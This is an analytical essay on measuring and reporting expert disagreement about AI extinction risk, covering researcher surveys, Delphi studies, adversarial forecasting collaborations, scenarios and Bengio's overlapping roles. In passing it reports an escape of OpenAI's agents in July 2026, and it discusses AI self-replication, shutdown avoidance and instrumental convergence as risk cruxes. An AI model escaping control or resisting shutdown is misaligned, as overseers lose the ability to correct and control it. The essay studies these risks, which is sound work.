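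The debate over whether humans were warming the planet had two recognisable positions. But experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction range from 0% to 100%. Someone who says 10% agrees with someone who says 1% that extinction probably won't happen, so it isn't obvious which two positions a writer should balance.

Surveys of AI researchers can partly make up for this by showing whether a view is rare among the people asked, though they cannot show who is right.

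### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts, a research group with ties to the AI safety community, has run the best-known series of surveys since 2016. In 2023 its lead researcher, Katja Grace, and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 2,778 people (15%) replied. The team paid respondents and described the topic in the invitation as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk.

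Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The team randomly assigned each of them one of three versions of the question. One referred to future AI advances in general, one specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced AI, and one set a limit of 100 years. The general version drew 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Answers ranged from 0% to 100% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the results, also covers a fourth question, about "extremely bad outcomes". On each of the four questions, a majority of respondents gave a probability of at least 5%, and between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%.

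The median was 10% for the version about inability to control AI and 5% for the general version. This makes no sense if the answers are careful estimates, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Perhaps the mention of control made a catastrophe easier to imagine. Wording can have a much larger effect. AI Impacts cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their extinction probabilities were lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI Impacts replies that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and that a respondent who meant a tiny number would more naturally have entered 0% or 1% than 5%.

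The team ran its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the details. The team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses (10%), and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The mean answer to the general question was 18.3% and the median 10%. With all three versions combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The commentator Hanania writes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that about a quarter gave 1% or less.

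The median doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median that much. The figures were also more than 18 months old when they were published, and they cannot reflect the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

A high estimate did not commit respondents to any policy. Asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have changed between the two surveys, but these results measure preferences about pace,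 not estimates of the chance of extinction.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, wanted to learn the reasons behind experts' estimates, so he did not ask for probabilities. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". At least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent, since a person can think a danger is both real and exaggerated. A journalist could use the first figure to report that AI experts are worried, or the second to report that many of them think the risks are exaggerated.

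A team at University College London produced the figure that people most often contrast with those of AI Impacts. It asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk, Portfolio reports. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, calls this "a very different story" from the headlines about doom. AI Impacts, which has an obvious interest in pointing out the survey's weaknesses, puts the response rate at 4%.

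### The people who did not reply

In the December 2024 survey, roughly 760 people, under 4% of those invited, gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance. Nobody knows what most of the others think. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may never have opened the 2023 survey, which would have inflated its results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, which could bias the results the other way.

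Grace's strongest reply draws on a question her team asked in 2023 about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. Someone who has barely considered the subject is unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey out of alarm about it. About 95% of those who answered any question got to the end, so few people left when they reached the questions on extinction.

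This doesn't rule out bias, but we can estimate how much a given bias would change the result. Suppose researchers who give at least 10% were three times as likely to reply in December 2024 as the others. The 51% in the results would then correspond to about 26% of the people invited. Even after that large correction, about a quarter of the field would hold a view that many people would call alarming.

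### Who counts as an expert

AI Impacts counts anyone who has published at certain venues as an expert. The rule is clear and leaves little to the organisers' judgement, but it includes people who have spent their careers making image recognition faster. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said that the impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been "a particular interest" of theirs.

One could instead ask people who study the danger. In Field's survey, respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. A panel split equally between safety researchers and people in industry would average 2.57 and seem to reject the statement, while a panel of academics and people in industry would lean towards it. The organiser could therefore determine the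 result by choosing whom to invite. The numbers are fragile, though, because the safety researchers' averages probably come from only seven people. All nine published averages for that group are multiples of one seventh to within rounding. Field found most of the group through a fellowship programme in AI safety that also funded his research.

Asking AI safety specialists about extinction risk oversamples people who were already worried. Their views are better informed than average, but they often chose the work because they already feared that outcome. Theologians similarly know the arguments for the existence of God better than most people do, but many of them believed in God before they took up theology.

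Staff at the leading AI companies are a third possible group. Grace's team thinks they were probably underrepresented in the December 2024 survey because these companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. These staff know the most about the newest systems, and some are very worried. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, claimed that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Statements from two outspoken people cannot show what thousands of their colleagues think, and nobody has published a proper survey of this group.

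Surveying whoever attends an event is the most extreme form of selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the talks began. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The audience was not a panel of experts, but the result shows how much a figure can depend on why people came. Some people would rather trust forecasters with a good record of prediction, and researchers have brought such forecasters together with AI specialists to see whether either group changes its view.

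### One distribution, written up three ways

In the December 2024 survey, about a quarter of respondents put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 1% or less, 51% put it at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. A writer could summarise these results in any of the following ways without stating a false number.

| Summary | What a reader is likely to conclude |
|---|---|
| "Experts are divided on whether AI could wipe out humanity." | There are two camps of similar size, and one of them expects extinction. |
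| "The median AI researcher puts the chance at 10%." | Most researchers would say something close to 10%. |
| "Half of AI researchers put the chance at 10% or more." | Half the field is alarmed. |

The word "divided" is accurate, but it suggests that the experts gave yes-or-no answers. 74% of the respondents put the chance below 25%, so a large majority thought that humanity would probably survive. A reader who hears only that experts are divided may also decide to ignore them until they agree. Hanania responds in much this way when he concludes from the data that the field "can't agree on anything". This overstates the disagreement, since about three-quarters of the respondents put the chance above 1%, and most people would not board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing.

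The median, 10%, is more informative but can be mistaken for a measurement. It doesn't show that a quarter of the respondents put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. It would be the same if every respondent had said 10%.

The third summary depends on which threshold the writer chooses. "Half of AI researchers put the chance below 10%" and "only a quarter put it at 25% or more" are just as true and sound much calmer. A writer can alarm people by reporting how many researchers are above a low threshold, or reassure them by using a high one.

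All three summaries also misreport the question as being about extinction alone. Respondents were asked about extinction *or* a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and AI Impacts says it doesn't know how they divided their estimates between the two. It suspects that the share for extinction is low, because some respondents wrote in other disasters.

A fairer version fits in one long sentence: "Of the AI researchers who answered, about a quarter put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power at 1% or less, half at 10% or more and a quarter at 25% or more, but nine in ten of those invited did not reply." A minister can read this in 20 seconds, and it would be hard to accuse of false balance or false consensus because it shows how the answers were distributed.

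### The test applied to the Safety Report

In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio's team wrote that "some" experts find human extinction plausible and "others" do not, but gave no number for either group.

The charge of false consensus is weak because the team says openly that expert opinion varies greatly. The team comes closest to claiming agreement when it states that current systems lack the capabilities for a loss of control. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys estimated what AI will do at any point in the future rather than what it can do now, so the figures cannot show whether a substantial share of experts would dispute that statement.

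False balance is harder to judge, because it depends on what probability counts as "plausible". About three-quarters of the respondents in December 2024 thought the outcome plausible if the word means a chance of more than 1%, and half did if it means at least 10%. The team's "others" hold that the danger will never arise or that people will stop it, so they presumably belong to the quarter who put the chance at 1% or less. A minister who took "some" and "others" to mean two equal camps would therefore, if anything, underestimate how many researchers take the danger seriously. This result is tentative because the response rate was 10%, and the survey came out seven months after the 2026 edition. However, the 2023 results had been available for two years when that edition appeared, and their median of 5% supports the same conclusion.

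The survey data therefore support neither charge. The phrase "some experts" is still a poor guide to opinion, because it could mean 3% of the field or 60%, and readers are likely to assume whichever number they already believed. Both accusations below depend on this ambiguity.

### The charge that the Safety Report dignifies fringe fears

One can build a case from the London survey that the Safety Report makes a marginal worry look respectable. It has four premises.

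1. Only a small minority of AI researchers take extinction seriously as a concern.
2. The evidence for the danger is speculative.
3. Bengio's team sets the fear beside the doubt without telling readers how many experts hold each view.
4. Governments will conclude that the two views have equal support.

If all four are true, this is the Boykoffs' complaint over again. The researchers behind the London survey supply support for the first premise. They wrote that the range of views in their field is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", as Tech Brew (2025) reported. (They had in mind leaders of AI companies and evangelists for the technology as well as self-proclaimed experts, so this was not a complaint about doomsayers only.)

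The first premise is the weakest. The London team asked for people's main worry, and a person can worry most about one thing while giving another a 10% chance. Nearly all homeowners insure against fire, though few would name it as their greatest fear. In the December 2024 survey, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Such systems are clearly not the field's main worry, but concern about them is too common to be a fringe view.

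A defender of the charge could make the more modest claim that only a fringe considers extinction the *most urgent* problem. The London figure supports this claim much better. But the claim leads to a different complaint, about how much space and prominence the Safety Report gives to extreme outcomes. It would not show that the team misdescribed the disagreement over how likely those outcomes are.

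The second premise is true. Laboratory studies and the events of July 2026 show some of the abilities that a catastrophe would require, and the rest is extrapolation. But the claim that AI will never acquire the remaining abilities is also a prediction about systems that nobody has built. The defender may reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever predicts the catastrophe, because humanity has survived every technology so far. That record is a decent reason to start from a low probability but a weaker reason to stay there, since none of those technologies could make its own plans.

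The third premise is correct. The fourth is plausible, but it is a claim about readers, and the Boykoffs counted newspaper articles without testing how readers understood them. A minister who reads that "some experts" fear extinction might take that to mean half the profession or a small fringe.

### The charge that the Safety Report dignifies unwarranted doubt

People who fear AI can make the opposite complaint. Field compares scepticism about AI safety to the climate scepticism that delayed policy, though he also warns against undue alarm. One could argue from his results that the experts who know the subject best are the most worried, that most of those who doubt the danger don't know the arguments for it, and that such uninformed doubt deserves little weight. By that argument, Bengio's team misleads governments when it lists the doubters' view as one respectable position among several.

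The 2023 survey provides some evidence for the first premise. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than the rest did. The difference is modest, and at least part of it could come from people who were already worried choosing to think about the subject.

Field provides more evidence on the second premise. He found that 63% of his respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that a capable AI system will tend to seek certain things, such as staying switched on, whatever its final goal is. Of those who knew well what scalable oversight was, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. He concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement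 with it.

Several of Field's own results count against this interpretation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Field also had each respondent read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and found no significant change of opinion afterwards. If ignorance were the main cause of doubt, the passage would probably have reduced that doubt a little, though people can't learn much in five minutes. The safety researchers were also less familiar than other respondents with some standard ideas in machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that the people who fear AI most know least about how it works.

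The AI Impacts figures also fit poorly with the theory that doubt comes from not knowing the arguments. If it did, respondents who had barely thought about the subject should have given much lower numbers than the rest, but their median was the same. The surveys asked different questions, so their results don't directly contradict each other. They do suggest that unfamiliarity explains less about people's estimates of the danger than about whether they agree with safety researchers' slogans.

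The third premise, that such doubt deserves little weight, is wrong about the doubters who matter most. LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor have heard the arguments for catastrophe many times and think they are bad. An objection can be sound even if most people who repeat it have never heard of instrumental convergence, and the Safety Report's readers need the best case for each position.

The comparison with climate also fails here. By 2001, a person who denied any human influence on the climate had to explain away decades of measurements, while a person who doubts that AI will cause extinction only has to reject an extrapolation. The doubter may be wrong, perhaps disastrously, but he isn't contradicting any observation, and Bengio's team would have had to overstate the evidence to dismiss him.

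A commenter on Hanania's essay points out that forecasters who give low estimates may be assuming that governments will ban or restrict dangerous AI. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% because she expects strict regulation agrees with the pessimists about the danger. If Bengio's team counts her among the doubters, and a government then decides not to regulate because of her estimate, the government will have removed her reason for giving it.

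## Forecasts, Delphi studies and structured debate

The Safety Report describes disagreement based on what experts have published. A researcher's low estimate may assume strict regulation, however, and nobody will know that unless they ask her. Eliciting disagreement means asking a known group of experts the same questions and having them answer in numbers, with reasons, under rules fixed in advance. One-off surveys on extinction do part of this, but respondents never see each other's reasons and so cannot reply.

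### Three rounds with 272 experts

In a Delphi study, researchers question a panel of experts, show them the group's answers and reasons without names, and then ask the same questions again. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague. Repeating the questions lets anyone who misread one correct their answer, so any remaining disagreement is more likely to be genuine.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the method with 272 experts from 37 countries, who rated 24 risks ranging from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could add their reasons. In October the researchers showed them charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous comments, and invited them to revise their answers. The researchers did the same in November with the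 October results. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. To rate a risk's severity over the next five years, each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert could therefore say that a risk would probably do minor damage but had a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. The experts did this once assuming that nobody takes further measures against AI risks, and once assuming that companies and governments take "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. Using two scenarios partly solves the problem of the researcher who is counting on regulation, but the description of the second was only one sentence long, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

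With no further measures, the experts on average put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. Their average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic measures, those first two estimates fell to 12%, but five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

In these estimates, "catastrophe" covers far more than extinction. An event could qualify by causing more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion or a worldwide loss of privacy. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after learning that some risks already cost more than that every year. An expert who expects ruinous cybercrime and one who expects an engineered pandemic could both answer 20%. Saeri and colleagues use forecasting tournaments as a comparison. Estimates for 2030 in those tournaments ranged from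 0.01% to 0.35%, and one tournament set its threshold at about 800 million deaths.

The panel was probably also more worried than AI researchers in general. Some members nominated themselves, and of the 826 people known to have been invited, 163 finished the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good generalist forecasters do.

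The experts also rated, on five-point scales, how exposed various groups are to each risk and how responsible those groups are for dealing with it. The researchers counted ratings as a consensus if at least 90% were within one point of the median and more than 60% were on the median itself. The paper's supplement gives the second figure as 50%. If 100 experts rated a cloud company's responsibility, and 55 chose "moderate", 36 chose a neighbouring answer and nine chose one of the extremes, the result would be a consensus according to the supplement but not according to the main text.

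Experts agreed most at the ends of the scale. Where the median answer was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings passed the test for agreement, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The experts largely agreed that users and the public are highly vulnerable, and that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI should do the most about it. Some of this agreement may come from the scale, since people who think a group is very vulnerable and people who think it is hopelessly vulnerable have to give the same answer.

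There was no consensus test for severity, the question governments most want answered, because the experts gave probability distributions instead of single ratings. Their central expectations were similar, at around "substantial" harm, but they differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power, which have no historical record, than about familiar problems such as cybercrime. They also had different priorities. When each expert chose three top concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists.

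The written comments explain some of these differences. On misalignment, some participants argued that today's AI systems have no goals of their own, so any harm must come from human values built into them. Others thought the danger unlikely but "rapidly catastrophic" if it arose. These reasons are more useful to a minister than a report that "some experts" are worried, because researchers can investigate the first group's claim about how AI systems work.

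It is unclear whether the rounds brought the experts closer together, because the main paper gives their final ratings but not how far these had moved since September. Saeri and colleagues write that the method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

A disagreement is empirical if enough evidence would end it. It is normative if people could know all the facts and still disagree, because they differ over what matters or who ought to act. Saeri and colleagues consider the disagreement over vulnerability largely empirical and the disagreement over responsibility largely normative. For example, how exposed hospitals are to AI failures is a question of fact, but whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for what its customers' AI agents do to each other depends on how much blame a distant cause deserves.

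In practice, judgments about facts and values are harder to separate. The researchers defined responsibility as a mix of obligation, capability and causal influence, and only obligation is clearly normative. One participant compared blaming developers for what users do with blaming knife-makers for stabbings, which is largely a point about where blame belongs. Another pointed out that cloud companies decide which bias checks their customers can buy and at what price, a factual claim that anyone could verify. Each participant had to express their whole view as one number from 1 to 5.

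Severity ratings also depend on value judgements. The scale puts a million deaths on the same level as a total surveillance state, so two experts who foresee the same future could rate it differently. Other disagreements come from definitions. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on arguments about AI risk from the Lex Fridman podcast, separates definitional and causal premises from factual and moral ones. Loss of control has two official definitions, so people using different ones would have a definitional dispute even if they agreed about everything that happened in July 2026.

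Governments need to know whether experts disagree about a fact or about a question such as who should bear the cost of an accident. If they disagree about a fact, a government can pay for research and should give weight to the experts' estimates in the meantime. But their training gives them no special authority on who should bear the cost, and that decision belongs to elected politicians. An assessment that avoids policy could therefore run a Delphi study on the likelihood of various harms and leave out the questions on responsibility.

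It would not be hard to organise. The UN Panel's 40 members could answer such questions anonymously through an online form in a few weeks. The Safety Report's team already has some experience, since six of the 33 writers of the 2026 edition also co-wrote the Delphi paper. The Panel would have to publish the full spread of answers as well as the average.

### Two camps and eight weeks of argument

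Adversarial collaboration demands more of participants. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe it in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tried this with AI risk in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a debate between 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement, in which fear of AI is common. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and in video calls,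 and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
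| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap in the first estimate shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, and nearly all of the change came from the concerned participants. This overstates the debate's effect, because many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard.

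The participants spent much of their time looking for "cruxes", questions that would have an answer by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. One of the top cruxes could be expected to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7. (The researchers measured this gap between a median pair of participants, so it differs slightly from the gaps between the group medians.)

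An invented example shows why the figure is so low. A concerned expert thinks there is a 50% chance that testers will find such capabilities by 2030. She would put the risk of catastrophe at 28% if they did and 12% if they didn't, so her estimate today is 20%. A sceptic thinks the chance of the finding is only 10%. He would put the risk at 1% if it happened and zero if it didn't, so his estimate today is 0.1%. If the testers find nothing, the gap between the two shrinks from 19.9 points to 12. If they find something, it grows to 27, because her estimate rises by more than his. The expected gap is 13.5 points on his odds and 19.5 on hers. If the two had agreed on the odds of the finding, the expected gap would have been the same as the present one. So a crux can be expected to narrow the gap between two people only if they disagree about the near future as well as the distant one, and most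 of the disagreement about 2100 did not show up in answers to the project's questions about 2030.

The project was better at explaining the disagreement than at reducing it. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause. The median sceptic had spent two working weeks on the subject and hardly changed their mind, which counts against the idea that people doubt the danger because they haven't studied it. The two groups agreed that AI would become very powerful this century, but differed over how soon it would surpass humans in everything that matters, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

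These differences came from two starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as humans were to large mammals on most continents. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see a dangerous capability demonstrated. A reader commenting on the results suggested that this had less to do with temperament than with the position each group was defending, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while anyone who predicts continuity can point to the record. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us how well the record can guide forecasts about a technology without precedent.

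A disagreement about how to reason is hard to classify as either empirical or normative. More evidence would eventually settle it, but the two sides disagree about how much to believe before they have that evidence. The same question divides people over the evidence dilemma.

The last row of the table shows that the size of the disagreement depended on the question. By the end of the project, the concerned group's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 160 times the sceptics'. When the researchers extended the period to 1,000 years and included outcomes such as a collapse in population or wellbeing, the concerned group's estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. An assessment could therefore report a deep split or near agreement, depending on which of the two questions it included.

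The study was small and the sceptics were mostly generalist forecasters, so it cannot show what would happen if two AI scientists such as Hinton and Narayanan worked together for eight weeks. The lack of movement in participants' views is not unusual, however. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers such projects across science. About 34% of its participants reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

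A peer-reviewed version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025, according to the reference list of Saeri and colleagues. Later work has made it harder to say which group deserves more trust. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, describes a 2025 check on the Institute's earlier tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters had also failed to persuade each other. Both groups had badly underestimated short-term AI progress, and the superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that then occurred. A good record in forecasting elections and wars may not carry over to AI, but forecasters who misjudged the speed of progress could still be right about extinction.

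An official assessment could hardly make 40 people do this, since the work took some participants up to 100 hours, but it could ask a few. For example, two members of the UN Panel might disagree about whether careless security or aims acquired in training better explain the OpenAI incident. They could write a page together on which experiment would distinguish between the two explanations and what result each of them expects. Governments would then know what to fund, even if neither member changed their mind.

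### Forecasts and scenarios in the 2026 edition

Bengio's team has already adopted a third method for the Safety Report. The 2026 edition uses forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD. A forecast gives a probability or date for an event that will either happen or not, while a scenario describes one way things could go.

In the Institute's study, experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by 2027, and a 50% chance that they would solve 75% by 2030. The best model at the time solved about a quarter of the full set. Bengio and colleagues presented the experts' answers as a forecast of "major progress", but the forecast was far too cautious. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier, as QbitAI reported in *The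 last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, so it has almost certainly passed 75% on the undergraduate-level problems, about four years early. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had corrected errors in 42% of its problems in June, which may account for part of the rise.

Bengio and colleagues also extrapolated the length of software task that AI agents finish 80% of the time. It stood at about half an hour and had been doubling every seven months, which would bring it to roughly five hours by the end of 2027. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time for the same measure at 4.2 months, which would bring it to about 22 hours by the same date. Other forecasts cannot be checked yet, such as the median estimate that AI will use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030.

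Numbers like these seldom show why experts hold their views, but conditional forecasts can help explain them. In the pilot study of faster AI progress, superforecasters gave 8% and specialists 20%. The superforecasters' estimates rose to 18% when the question assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Much of the gap may therefore come from different expectations about automated research, which governments can monitor.

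*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents the OECD's scenarios. The scenarios draw on expert insights and a trial version of the OECD's indicators of AI capability, according to a summary in the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The paper also compares each scenario with an older technology.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Comparison |
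|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human help | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster after about 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can use a computer and correct its mistakes, but cannot readily learn new skills | Antibiotics, after the easy discoveries had been made |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that completes many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
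| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people in cognitive tasks and sets its own course towards broad goals | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially |

Each scenario comes with the assumptions that lead to it, which helps explain why experts differ. Someone who expects a stall probably believes that larger training runs will bring diminishing returns or that investors will lose patience, and a minister can watch for both. But the scenarios don't bring the experts closer together. Optimists and pessimists can all agree that the four paths are plausible, and the Singapore Consensus relies on the same undemanding kind of agreement.

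Such a set of scenarios is also unlikely to be wrong, since it runs from stagnation to human-level AI. Events in 2026 do count against the first scenario, in which rapid gains end after 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could complete software tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time. The slower paths remain possible, because progress could still stall at this higher level and software tasks are a poor guide to whether AI can learn on the job.

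Official bodies find scenarios easy to adopt because nobody has to commit to a probability. The British government's science office, GO-Science, has published its own set of five, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". Its *AI Scenarios 2030* lists among its key findings that AI capabilities "will continue to increase", while Hobbs and colleagues treat a stall as plausible. A government that received both documents would have to work out whether the two teams of experts disagreed or had only drawn their scenarios differently. If both teams had given probabilities for their scenarios, any disagreement would be easy to see, and by 2030 anyone could check which team had been more accurate.

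## Chairs, authors and perceived neutrality

Somebody has to choose the experts for an assessment and write up what they think. Yoshua Bengio has been one of the people doing this in all three series of AI assessments. He also campaigns for limits on AI and helps run a non-profit that is building an AI system. Whether this makes the documents less neutral depends on the kind of neutrality one wants.

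### Four kinds of neutrality

People who call a panel neutral may mean that its members have no money, work or prestige at stake in the answer, or that they had no view on the question beforehand. They may also mean that the panel's membership is balanced as a whole, or that its procedure would catch a biased member's mistakes.

A panel can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a health ministry asks whether a new painkiller is safe. A pharmacologist who owns shares in the manufacturer has a stake, even if she has no opinion about the drug. A colleague who once published a paper calling it dangerous has a prior view but no financial stake. A panel that includes both is balanced, although neither is neutral. The ministry might trust even a panel of shareholders if an outside statistician reran every calculation and published the results.

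Every serious candidate for an AI panel has prior views. A computer scientist who has thought about whether AI could escape human control, for example, probably has an opinion on it. Most experts also have a stake in the findings, because they work for AI companies, take grants from donors who care about AI, or advise governments. The Singapore Consensus is the clearest example, since many of the researchers who drew up its list of priorities could apply for the money if funders followed it. So the practical question is usually whether a panel's balance and procedures make up for its members' stakes and prior views.

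### Bengio's positions

Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, set out most of Bengio's official positions and asked whether anyone checks how they interact.

| Position | What it allows him to do |
|---|---|
| Chair of the Safety Report (last documented term to March 2026) | Set the scope, choose the writers and senior advisers, and take final responsibility for the text |
| Co-chair of the UN Panel since March 2026 | Settle the Panel's working rules with Maria Ressa and up to three vice-chairs |
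| Member of the committees that planned and steered the Singapore Consensus | Help draft the list of research priorities |
| Founder and co-president of LawZero, a non-profit | Develop "Scientist AI", a system meant to be safe by design |
| Adviser since July 2025 to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute | Help guide the direction of the research |
| Chair of the group advising Canada's AI Safety Institute, and member of a scientific panel under the EU's AI Act | Advise governments that also receive the assessments |

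Bengio also founded Mila, the Quebec institute that supplies staff for the Safety Report, and the British government has twice given Mila a contract for this work without competition. The first was worth £200,000, and the reason given on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, was that only Mila could supply the services. The second, for the 2026 edition, was worth £720,000 and ran from June 2025 to March 2026, according to its Find a Tender entry. *International Resource* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's notice of the second contract, states that the government needed an outside organisation to hire and pay the people who would deliver the report, including specialist writers. This keeps the writers off the government's payroll, which helps their independence from ministers, but it makes them more dependent on Bengio.

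The Alignment Project is a less obvious connection between OpenAI and Bengio, whose team assesses OpenAI's models in the Safety Report. The fund has about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The AI Security Institute also lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the backers. The fund awarded LawZero up to £697,756 over 21 months for a project that Bengio leads. If the fund pools its money, about a fifth of that grant came from OpenAI.

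The grant process had safeguards. More than 800 applicants competed, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the 101 on the shortlist before the AI Security Institute funded 60 of them. The government told the House of Lords that Bengio's advisory board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". Kahl points out that the government did not answer another part of the same question, about which interests the advisers had declared and whether any had stood aside. The board could also have influenced the fund's priorities before anyone applied, but only if the government had consulted the advisers before it announced the board, because it published the first call for applications that same day.

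### The case that his roles compromise the assessments

Kahl describes his criticisms as questions for institutions, "not allegations against the scientist". In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) observe that the UN Panel's emphasis on frontier AI mirrors the research agendas of some of its most prominent members, but say they do not doubt those members' integrity.

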